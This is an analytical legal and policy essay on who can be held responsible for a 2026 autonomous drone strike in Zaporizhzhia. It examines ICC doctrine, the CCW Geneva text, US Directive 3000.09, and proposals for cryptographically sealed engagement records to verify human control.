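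Prosecutors can start with both theories. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* recounts that the ICC has issued warrants for a Russian defence minister and three senior officers over attacks on Ukraine's electrical infrastructure. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that many of the installations were civilian, and that the harm from attacking any military ones would have been clearly excessive. Prosecutors could use the same two-part argument in a case about petrol stations.

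### The commander

A commander who ordered the strike is liable for the order, much as the crew is for carrying it out. If the commander lied to the crew about who used the station, the crew may be innocent and the commander still guilty, because the Rome Statute covers committing a crime through another person.

Command responsibility applies to superiors who did not order the crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that people under the commander's effective control committed a crime as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew or should have known they were committing the crime or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

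"Should have known" is a negligence standard, lower than the standard for the crew. ICC judges held in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that it includes a duty to find out what one's forces are doing. The Yugoslavia tribunal had a stricter test, which required that the commander had information that should have prompted further enquiry.

A Russian commander in the area would probably meet either test for attacks on petrol stations. The defence ministry had publicly announced such attacks before 6 July. Later that month Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, published a video of strikes on nine stations, with people and cars visible near some of them, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian army destroys more than 200 gas stations in Ukraine*. Because the video came later and from other regions, it shows only that Russian units could see who was there. By October, Russian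 strikes had destroyed more than 300 stations in six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Российские удары разрушили более 300 украинских АЗС за полгода* (2026), so superiors evidently did not stop the campaign.

Responsibility for the deaths depends more on what a commander knew about the software. Meduza reports that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May, so by July somebody may have known how often they crashed or attacked the wrong thing. Test reports, and evidence of who received them, could show whether the commander knowingly took that risk. A commander who had never asked for such reports would look negligent, but negligence is enough for liability only under command responsibility, which also requires a crime by subordinates.

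Commanders also order many strikes, which raises the chance that at least one will kill a civilian. Suppose each strike has an independent 4% chance of doing so. A crew that launches one drone will probably not kill a civilian, but a commander who orders 100 such strikes has about a 98% chance of causing at least one civilian death. The commander can therefore be virtually certain that the campaign will kill civilians, but not that any particular launch will. Whether that would satisfy Article 30 is unsettled, because courts normally assess each attack separately. If it did, the campaign's planners would be easier to convict of the killings than the crews who launched the drones.

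None of this helps assign responsibility until investigators identify the drone's unit. Press accounts of the strike name neither a Russian unit nor an officer, and the drone sent back no footage that its unit could have posted.

### The people who trained and loaded the software

The person who loaded the object classes and the engineers who trained the model are in different legal positions. A planner who entered "propane tank" for a mission to a known petrol station took part in the attack, and a court could treat that person like a member of the crew. An engineer who trained the model to recognise propane tanks months earlier only made the attack possible, and is more likely to be charged with assisting it.

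To convict someone of assisting a crime at the ICC, prosecutors must generally prove that the person acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only a substantial contribution and knowledge that it would help the crime. The Rome Statute also covers people who contribute to a group's crime knowing that the group intends it, which may be the easier way to prosecute a development team.

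The class of object an engineer trains a model to recognise is useful evidence of purpose. An engineer who chose trucks can plausibly say that armies use them, but propane tanks have far fewer military uses. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol-station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. An engineer might answer that the tanks were convenient test objects and that someone else decided where to fly. To rebut that, a prosecutor would need the request for the new class, messages about its intended use, and the training images, which would be hard to explain away if they showed tanks beside pumps under a station canopy.

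If the drone hit the wall because it wasn't designed to avoid buildings, the engineers may have been negligent, but the Rome Statute doesn't punish engineers for negligence. Nvidia is even further from liability, because selling a general-purpose product that reaches a weapon through resellers doesn't show that the company intended to help this attack or knew about it.

### The Russian state

Russia's responsibility is the same whether a person or software selected the tank, because Russian soldiers launched the drone. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. The general law of state responsibility also attributes soldiers' conduct to their state, even when they exceed their orders.

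A claimant would still have to prove that Russian forces launched the drone and that the attack broke a rule. The drone's model and the direction it came from would help show who launched it. To show that the attack broke a rule, the claimant could argue that the station was civilian, that the expected harm was excessive, or that Russia failed to take feasible precautions. The last argument fits the crash well because Russia sent an explosive drone past apartment buildings, apparently with no means of calling it off, in a city where it was still testing the system.

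A claimant generally doesn't have to prove that any particular Russian soldier had a guilty mind. Knowledge still matters under some rules, since proportionality depends on the harm attackers should have expected. But the claimant can rely on what a reasonable attacker would have foreseen and doesn't need to identify the person who loaded the file.

Finding a court is the larger problem. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the court in Strasbourg cannot hear a claim against it about a death in 2026. Russia also does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Relatives can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register only records claims and does not decide or pay them.

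### Does autonomy leave an accountability gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers could not have predicted or controlled the machine's choice, the commander's orders would not have determined it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

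In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch accepted that a person who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a crime would be guilty, but expected such cases to be rare. It argued that command responsibility would seldom apply, because a machine has no mental state and so can't commit the underlying crime. Victims would also struggle to sue, because the law often shields armed forces and their suppliers from such claims.

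Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a human programs the weapon and a human decides to use it. On this view, people who deploy a weapon are responsible for its foreseeable results, as they are with artillery.

Schmitt's reply is convincing for the attack on the station. Sparrow had in mind machines whose choices their users could not predict, but people reportedly trained this drone to find propane tanks and sent it to a petrol station. If it had blown up a tank, it would have done what they wanted. The objection about command responsibility also fails here, because the commander's subordinates are the crew, who can commit a crime.

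There is a gap in responsibility for the three deaths, but autonomy did not create most of it. The deaths were foreseeable, which is enough to blame the people who launched the drone and may be enough to hold Russia responsible. Under Article 30, foreseeability is not enough to convict anyone of intentionally attacking those three people, and it would not be enough if a drone flying to fixed coordinates had hit the wall. For the same reason, the ICC may be unable to convict a reckless gunner, which is an awkward consequence of Schmitt's comparison with artillery.

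Autonomy makes it harder to hold anyone criminally responsible. A pilot who saw people below and flew on would have had the knowledge that prosecutors need to prove. Without a pilot, that knowledge may be split between an engineer who knows how often the drone crashes and a commander who knows how many people use the station, so that neither knows enough to be guilty.

Sparrow's argument would be stronger if the software had turned away from the tanks and attacked a bus, provided that nobody had put buses on its target list and earlier flights had given no warning of such an error. The crew would then have intended to attack the station but not the bus, and no one would have been reckless about that mistake. But a force that launches such software over a city after inadequate testing has taken a risk it could have measured, so some blame would remain.

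### Criminal proceedings so far

Ukraine's criminal case over the attacks of 6 July concerns a suspected violation of the laws and customs of war combined with intentional killing, according to Irtafax. It is unclear from the report whether the case covers only the Zaporizhzhia strike. No suspect appears to have been named publicly, and neither the charge nor the report mentions autonomous targeting.

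The exact charge affects what prosecutors must prove. If they have to prove intentional killing, Ukraine's criminal code requires only that the killer foresaw the death and knowingly accepted it, even without wanting it. That is close to recklessness and much easier to prove than virtual certainty. Prosecutors may not have to prove even this form of intent. For a fatal bombing on 26 July that also damaged a petrol station in the city, regional prosecutors used Part 2 of Article 438, which The Public's *Russia has attacked Zaporizhzhia with KAB bombs* describes as a war crime resulting in death. Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes gas station in Kherson region* (2026) describes the case over a fatal drone attack on 5 June in the same way. If the Zaporizhzhia case rests on the same provision, prosecutors could prove a deliberate attack on a civilian station and then show that it caused the deaths.

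Ukraine's prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, counts more than 16,000 proceedings over short-range drone attacks on civilians, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine investigates over 16,000 Russian drone strikes on civilians* (2026), but the article's yearly figures add up to only about 13,300. Kravchenko says investigators are identifying operators, units and commanders, and already have names in some cases. Russia denies intentionally targeting civilians.

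Ukraine is also pursuing the top of the chain of command. Its security service (SSU) and prosecutor general have declared General Valery Gerasimov a suspect in absentia for commanding the attack on Kyiv on 2 July 2026. The allegation that he ordered strikes on civilian infrastructure throughout the full-scale war could support a wider case about strikes on petrol stations, but it doesn't connect him to this drone.

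The ICC could also take up the strike. It has been investigating crimes in Ukraine since March 2022 and has jurisdiction over crimes committed there, including those by nationals of non-member states such as Russia. It has announced no warrant over the Zaporizhzhia strike, and it can't hold a trial without the accused present. Ukrainian courts can, so a judgment in absentia in Ukraine is more likely, if investigators can establish who launched the drone.

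## The Geneva text and US Directive 3000.09: what states must be able to show

Prosecutors' work would be easier if armies had to record what their weapons detected and attacked. In September 2026, the CCW's 128 parties agreed in Geneva on a text on autonomous weapons. Both that text and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, call for human judgement and legal review, but neither appears to require a record of an individual strike that anyone outside the armed forces could examine.

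### Three years of drafting

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft known as the rolling text. It finished during the night of Friday 4 September according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), or in the early hours of 5 September according to Human Rights Watch. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

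Delegates' remarks help explain how the wording came about and how governments interpret it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) and similar transcripts record these remarks, but the transcripts are unofficial and produced by speech-recognition software. One quotes the chair as describing a requirement of "controlling human judgment", when he presumably said "control and human judgement".

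### Which weapons the text covers

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets. On the last evening the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the final version of this paragraph.

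According to the United Nations transcript of that evening, he said that a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose. The text would therefore apparently cover a Kargu-2 even when an operator picked every target. This makes it easier to establish that the text applies to a weapon, because examiners can learn what recovered software can do. They would still need evidence from the flight to judge whether people had enough control over a particular attack.

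In den Bosch also distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon picks its own, and a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks from a class counts as autonomous. He implied that a weapon sent against a specific group, which resembles the Pentagon's category for "specific target groups", does not. On that reading, the text might not cover the swarm that Just Security imagined hunting a scattered tank formation.

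"Propane tank" is a class of target, so the Geneva text would cover the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike if it searched for any propane tank. But a planner could claim to have chosen the group of tanks at that one station. To test that claim, an investigator would need to know what the planner had seen of the station before launch, and the attacker would hold most of that evidence.

### What the negotiators changed

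Human Rights Watch reports that the final text affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It also says that Russia, the United States and some other governments demanded changes that diluted provisions with broad support. The table compares the December draft with what Human Rights Watch, the chair and Türkiye have said about later versions.

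| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed to comply with international law, in particular humanitarian law | Requirement kept, but Human Rights Watch says the text now refers only to humanitarian law |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Reference cut |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the weapon without human intervention | Türkiye reads the final clause as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person authorised earlier |
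| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Design and development | States to take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development cut |
| Understanding the weapon | States to ensure that users understand its capabilities, limitations and effects | States to ensure that people can understand its use and anticipated effects |
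| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | None of these words | In the draft by early September, cut before adoption |
| Investigation | "Effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents | Chair shortened the clause on 3 September |

The scope of the control requirement is slightly uncertain. A week after the adoption, In den Bosch said the requirement concerned "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. That phrase could include human rights law. This would matter for evidence because human rights courts have held that the right to life requires states to investigate killings by their own forces.

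The December draft called on states to exercise control by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and by keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter. These measures are useful, but the draft did not call on states to keep a record that could later prove what limits they had set.

In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on manufacture, which shows how hard it was to agree on wording even for existing law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He suggested that a future negotiation might take up the paragraph. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

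### The short life of "traceable"

On 2 September, the day before the chair circulated his revised draft, delegates debated a clause on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico's delegate said such terms provide a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Ukraine's delegate called the clause "ordinary common sense", because anyone responsible for a weapon would want it to be reliable and predictable.

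Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Either qualifier is reasonable, because no weapon is perfectly predictable in battle, but it lets each state decide how much predictability is enough.

Britain's delegate said that "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning and generally did not refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct an AI system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. The delegate suggested referring simply to explainability.

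In den Bosch kept the disputed terms in his draft of 3 September and added an explanation of what they required, although he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law. The text the group adopted about a day and a half later omitted the terms. Human Rights Watch does not identify which state asked for this cut. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute.

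Of the four terms, traceability is the most relevant to a strike. As Britain used the term, it would require a record of what the software detected and how it arrived at a target. The accounts of the Zaporizhzhia attack lack this evidence. But Britain wanted the explanations to go to the people who decide on the weapon's development and use, so a state could have met the requirement without releasing the records outside its defence ministry. Even so, the deletion removed a reason to build weapons that keep such records.

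The wording that replaced "are understood" is also weaker. In den Bosch argued that nobody can guarantee understanding, so the text should ensure only that people can understand the weapon. This is partly right, since a state cannot directly observe what an officer understands. But it could require officers to train and pass a test, and the results would later be evidence of what they knew.

The chair's revision of the clause on investigation left even less room for outside scrutiny. Peru would have accepted removing the word "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty did not lie exclusively within a state's own jurisdiction. The chair instead reduced the clause to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The clause probably survived in some form, because he later listed accountability measures among the text's contents. If so, it would leave Russia to investigate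 the Zaporizhzhia strike itself and decide whom to tell.

Türkiye's delegate put on record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That statement doesn't bind other governments, but the December draft had encouraged states only to exchange their practices on legal reviews, voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

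### The two-year mandate

The experts asked the Review Conference, which the CCW's parties hold every five years, to endorse their text and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. The proposal failed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop".

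The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to continue work for two years. A group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", according to Anews.

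Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve none of the outstanding issues. Under the new mandate, the experts are also supposed to produce an instrument. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can stop the instrument from becoming binding. States can also try to restore what they lost in September, since the experts presented their text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

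### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules cite several totals, which measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's members. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The Red Cross refers to 163 states that, in a UN General Assembly committee in October, called for negotiating an instrument. Not all 163 belong to the CCW, and voting for a resolution in New York commits a government to less than taking a negotiating position in Geneva does.

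Austria says states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that some states see gaps in accountability because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the group argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

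The Red Cross also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. ICRC (2026) proposes restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. A tank would qualify but a petrol station would not, even if soldiers refuelled there, so an attacker could not send an autonomous weapon to search for propane tanks at the station.

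That restriction would also be unusually easy to check. To find out whether a weapon was built to target civilian objects, an investigator can start with the list of object classes on its computer, although they would have to recover it first. Checking whether a commander exercised "context-appropriate" judgement is harder because the investigator has to reconstruct what the commander knew. The proposal would therefore help outside investigators more than most of the September text would.

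### The case that existing law suffices

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. Russia holds that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. It considers human control important for complying with the law, but thinks each state should decide what form that control takes.

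According to a March 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, the United States also holds that existing law suffices. In the September talks, the American delegate argued more narrowly that the text should state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one, because states are parties to different treaties. Neither the United States nor Türkiye, for example, is a party to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye's delegate insisted that every "must" in the text applied to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

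The argument for relying on existing law is strong where the proposed rules would repeat existing prohibitions. Deliberately attacking a civilian petrol station is a crime whether the attacker uses a drone or a rifle. A new treaty repeating this prohibition would not have made the Zaporizhzhia strike easier to prosecute, because the main obstacles are identifying the crew and proving what its members knew.

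Existing law limits whom armies may attack, but no general rule requires them to keep records of what an autonomous weapon detected or which object classes its crew loaded. Russia prefers to let each state choose its own form of control, which makes this gap worse because a government can then declare that its control was adequate without producing evidence. A binding treaty might not close the gap either, because its supporters have concentrated on prohibitions and human control.

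### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 governs the weapons that the American armed forces develop, buy and use. Its central rule is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits a drone to search for its own targets without a person approving each one, provided that the drone passes the necessary tests and reviews.

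The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to check the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request input from an operator. Engineers must test the weapon again after any change to its software, including changes made by machine learning. A force that retrained its recognition model several times a day, as Scaleout envisages, would find this demanding, but each round of testing should produce a report.

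Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces may field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

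The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which is "traceable". That principle calls for relevant personnel to understand the technology and for methods, data sources and design documents to be "transparent and auditable". American policy therefore already included a version of the word that the Geneva experts deleted. Like the British explanation, the principle mainly concerns how people build and understand a system, and its intended auditors work for the government or its contractors.

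### The update that was due in September

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and, according to Hindustan Times, ordered annual reviews after that. No revised version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the provisions on testing and traceability have changed.

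NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes new doctrine on how US forces choose targets, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine calls current systems "human in the loop" and envisages future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

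A Pentagon official responded that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That could be true of present practice, but it does not limit what the armed forces do later. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released the current version, and the latest public one dates from 2018. Outsiders would need the current version to judge whether an American strike followed the rules.

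### What would be on file after a strike

If a force followed both documents and one of its autonomous drones then hit an apartment building beside a petrol station, the force would have some paperwork from complying, mostly about the weapon and hardly any about the flight.

| Possible record | Geneva text | Directive 3000.09 | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of the weapon | Called for | Required | The state, unless it chooses to share |
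| Test results | Called for in the December draft | Required | Officials and testers |
| Senior approval | Not mentioned in the December draft | Required for most autonomous weapons | Officials |
| Area, time and object classes for the mission | December draft asks for limits, not for a stored copy | Weapon must keep to the commander's intentions, with no express duty to store them | Whoever holds the mission file |
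| What the software detected and selected | No clear basis after the removal of traceability | No express duty | Whoever recovers the drone, if it made a record |
| Investigation of the incident | Internal in the December draft | A matter for other Pentagon rules | The state, unless it publishes |

Test reports and the approval file might still show which officials knew that earlier drones had often crashed into buildings. In the United States, Congress can demand such files, and journalists can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, although the government can withhold classified material. A foreign court or a UN commission would depend on the state's cooperation. Russia, for example, has refused to cooperate with the UN commission investigating the war in Ukraine.

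None of these files would show whether software chose a propane tank that evening or the crew had chosen a fixed point. An investigator would need data from the drone or the crew's computers to establish that. A force could delete this data the next day without breaking any express rule in the December draft or the 2023 directive.

The December draft asked states to ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Self-destruction may protect civilians from an armed drone that has failed to find a target, but it may also destroy the only record of what the drone was looking for. The draft did not ask states to keep a copy of that record.

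## Sealed engagement records: a proposal for proving human control

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes that armies record every attack by a remotely controlled weapon and seal the record so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics who want limits on robotic weapons. The records would be evidence that states were obeying a treaty banning autonomous weapons. A state would have to show that a person had controlled an attack, whereas in Libya and Zaporizhzhia outsiders had to work out whether software had been in control.

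Inspecting weapons in advance would not be enough, because a software change can make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that its owners may obscure or encrypt it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that a state could also install a different version after the inspectors leave. He quotes an American commission on artificial intelligence, which called arms control of such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

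*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Nuclear inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for software, so Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they happened.

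### What an army would record

The record would cover the moments just before the operator selects a target, the selection, and the command to attack. It would contain the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands the control station received, and a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls. It would also identify the operator and the commander accountable for the attack. Each might carry a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon would not work without it.

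The state would keep this record. A device at the control station would store only the time of the command and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes.

A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired and store a hash of the weapon's data. Straight after the command to attack, the control station would send its hash and time to the weapon. If inspectors found these on the weapon, they would know it had been in contact with that control station. They could also check whether the command came before the shot and so could have caused it.

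The treaty organisation could ask for the full record if it had enough evidence to suspect an autonomous attack. Grounds for suspicion would include reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Gubrud later suggested adding a quota of random checks. Altmann would have the organisation wait, perhaps for months, until the information no longer mattered to the fighting.

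The 2013 paper would also require commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", so having a human press the button would not be enough. A pilot who could identify a camouflaged tank only by the outline that software had drawn around it would not meet that standard. The screen recording would show this, as well as whether the pilot had studied the picture for ten seconds or confirmed the outline at once.

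Such a record would be more useful if it included the version of the recognition software. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that staff must be able to see which model, version, data and rules shaped the software's output.

### How a hash seals a file

A cryptographic hash works as a seal because the same file always gives the same code, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. Nobody can recover the file from the code.

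A toy hash shows how changing a mission file can change its hash. Suppose the file contains only three numbers: 14 for the search area, 20 for the time limit in minutes and 7 for the object class. The toy hash multiplies the first number by 31 and adds the second, giving 14 × 31 + 20 = 454. It then multiplies that result by 31 and adds the third, giving 454 × 31 + 7 = 14,081. The hash is the remainder after dividing by 1,009, which is 964. If someone changes the time limit to 60 minutes, the hash becomes 186.

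This toy is easy to cheat because it has only 1,009 possible codes. A forger would need about a thousand tries, on average, to find a different mission that also gives 964. SHA-256, a widely used standard, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible codes, far too many to search. It turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3.

### A deposit before launch

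No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons, and the Geneva negotiators removed traceability from their text, although Stop Killer Robots had asked them to restore it. But armies could use hashes without a ban. Altmann suggests that states could begin with voluntary records, as long as an intermediary they trust holds the hashes. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes a similar deposit for nuclear weapons.

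For a drone that selects its own target, the deposit should be made before launch. In an invented example, a unit loads a mission file and software into drone 412 and calculates their hash. At 17:40 the unit sends the hash and the drone's number to an outside depositary, which adds the time from its own clock. At 18:25 the drone hits a building. An inspector recovers the onboard computer, copies the mission file and software, and calculates the same hash from them.

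The match proves that these files existed by 17:40 and that nobody has altered them since. If the file allows a 60-minute search, the unit can't claim later that it set a 20-minute limit. The side that recovered the wreck also can't have added "school bus" to the list of object classes. This would help when only one side has examined the evidence, as in Zaporizhzhia. A hash that Russia had deposited before the strike would have confirmed that Ukraine's copy of the files was genuine.

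A match doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the files, because a clerk can deposit a mission that no commander has opened. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI systems, notes that logging can support human oversight but does not amount to it. A digital signature from the commander would help only if outsiders could establish whose signature it was. Even then, it would not show that the commander had understood the settings.

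The match also doesn't prove that the drone behaved as its files specified. A fault could have sent it outside its area, or the software could have mistaken a civilian crane for a missile launcher while staying within every limit. The drone might also have used other files, perhaps from a second computer that the explosion destroyed. And unless the depositary accepts only one deposit per drone, a unit could deposit many different missions and later present the most innocent one.

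A mismatch does not prove cheating either, because fire or impact may have damaged the storage, and one altered bit changes the whole hash. Depositing a separate hash for each file, or for each small block of a large file, would let an inspector confirm whatever survived.

An enemy who stole the stored hash of a short mission file could work out its contents by hashing every plausible mission until one matched. With 1,000 possible areas, 60 time limits and 50 object classes, there are only three million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try in seconds. Gubrud and Altmann write that someone who stole the hashes would get only "strings of gibberish", which is true for a long video but not for a short mission file. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

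### With and without a link

When a drone has a link to its control station, much of the evidence reaches the ground before the drone explodes. A pilot using target lock marks an object while the video is still arriving, so the station can seal the picture, the mark and the time. Altmann proposes a similar arrangement for weapons that destroy themselves, in which the weapon would send its data to the control station before the attack and the station would calculate both hashes.

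If jamming then cuts the link, the station's record stops. It would still show that a person chose an object, but not whether the lock slipped to another truck on the final approach. In the original scheme, the control station also sends its code to the weapon only after the command to attack, when jamming may already have cut the link, so the lack of a code on the weapon would be weak evidence that software had chosen the target.

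If a drone has no communications link, an army can record outside it only what people decided before launch. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep commanders responsible for systems that may be far from them in place and time. A sealed directive could state the area, the time limit, the object classes, the age of the reconnaissance and the name of the officer who approved them. Australia already requires some of this paperwork. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), its defence policy makes an identifiable officer accountable for each function that uses AI, and requires documentation whenever that accountability passes to another officer.

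Even a complete directive would leave part of the attack unrecorded. Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the individual target. Sari argues that nobody can fully meet this duty when activating an autonomous weapon, because the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked. For a drone sent to find a propane tank at a known petrol station, a sealed file could hold the reconnaissance pictures, their date and the reasons for treating the station as military, but not which tank would be attacked, because the software would pick one only on arrival.

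| Evidence | Drone with a link | Drone without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Mission file and software | Hash deposited before launch | Hash deposited before launch |
| What a person saw of the target | Video at the control station | Only pictures from before launch |
| Choice of the particular object | Pilot's command and its time | Only on the drone, if it made a record |
| Chance to stop the attack | Times when the link worked, and any command to abort | None after launch |
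| Final approach | Video until the link fails | Only on the drone, if it made a record |

### Lost, forged and withheld records

An army can keep copies of a control station's records elsewhere in case the station is lost, since any copy with a matching hash is as good as the original. But a drone flying without a link can't send out a copy of what it detects.

Inspectors will find it harder to detect that a unit never made a record than that it altered one. Suppose that 1% of the records behind an army's deposits show no human decision. An inspector who checks 100 at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 raises the chance to about 95%, even if the army has made many thousands of attacks. But the inspector can sample only attacks for which a unit deposited a hash, so random checks will not find autonomous attacks for which it deposited nothing.

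*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a scheme in which each new entry in a warhead's history includes a hash of the previous entry, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Linking engagement records in this way would reveal whether a unit had later deleted one. To find an attack that a unit never recorded, inspectors would still need outside evidence, such as wreckage with a serial number that matches no deposit.

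A hash also seals a false record as securely as a true one. An army could film a soldier pressing a button while software chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and they aim only to make the evidence hard to forge. A forger would need a convincing video ready at the moment of the attack, and inspectors could compare it with the site, the weather and witnesses' accounts. Altmann acknowledged in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied cheating systematically.

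Questioning people would make forgery harder. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), who study autonomous cyber weapons, argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that officials can easily fabricate a written notification but would struggle to keep a false story consistent through repeated questioning. They want parliamentary committees to hold closed sessions to question the staff who reviewed a deployment. Inspectors could similarly interview the operator named in an engagement record. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of their argument, but it is plausible, particularly if inspectors interview crew members separately.

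If a state refuses to hand over a record, the treaty organisation has only a hash, from which it can learn nothing about the attack. The scheme therefore needs a rule for refusals, but neither the 2013 paper nor Altmann's later version includes one. A treaty could, for example, let inspectors presume that software chose the target if a state produces no record. That would be harsh on an army that lost its records in the fighting, but it would give every army a reason to keep copies.

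National parliaments can't easily replace the inspectors. Malik and colleagues examined six parliamentary oversight bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive the kind of notification they propose. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular ongoing operations.

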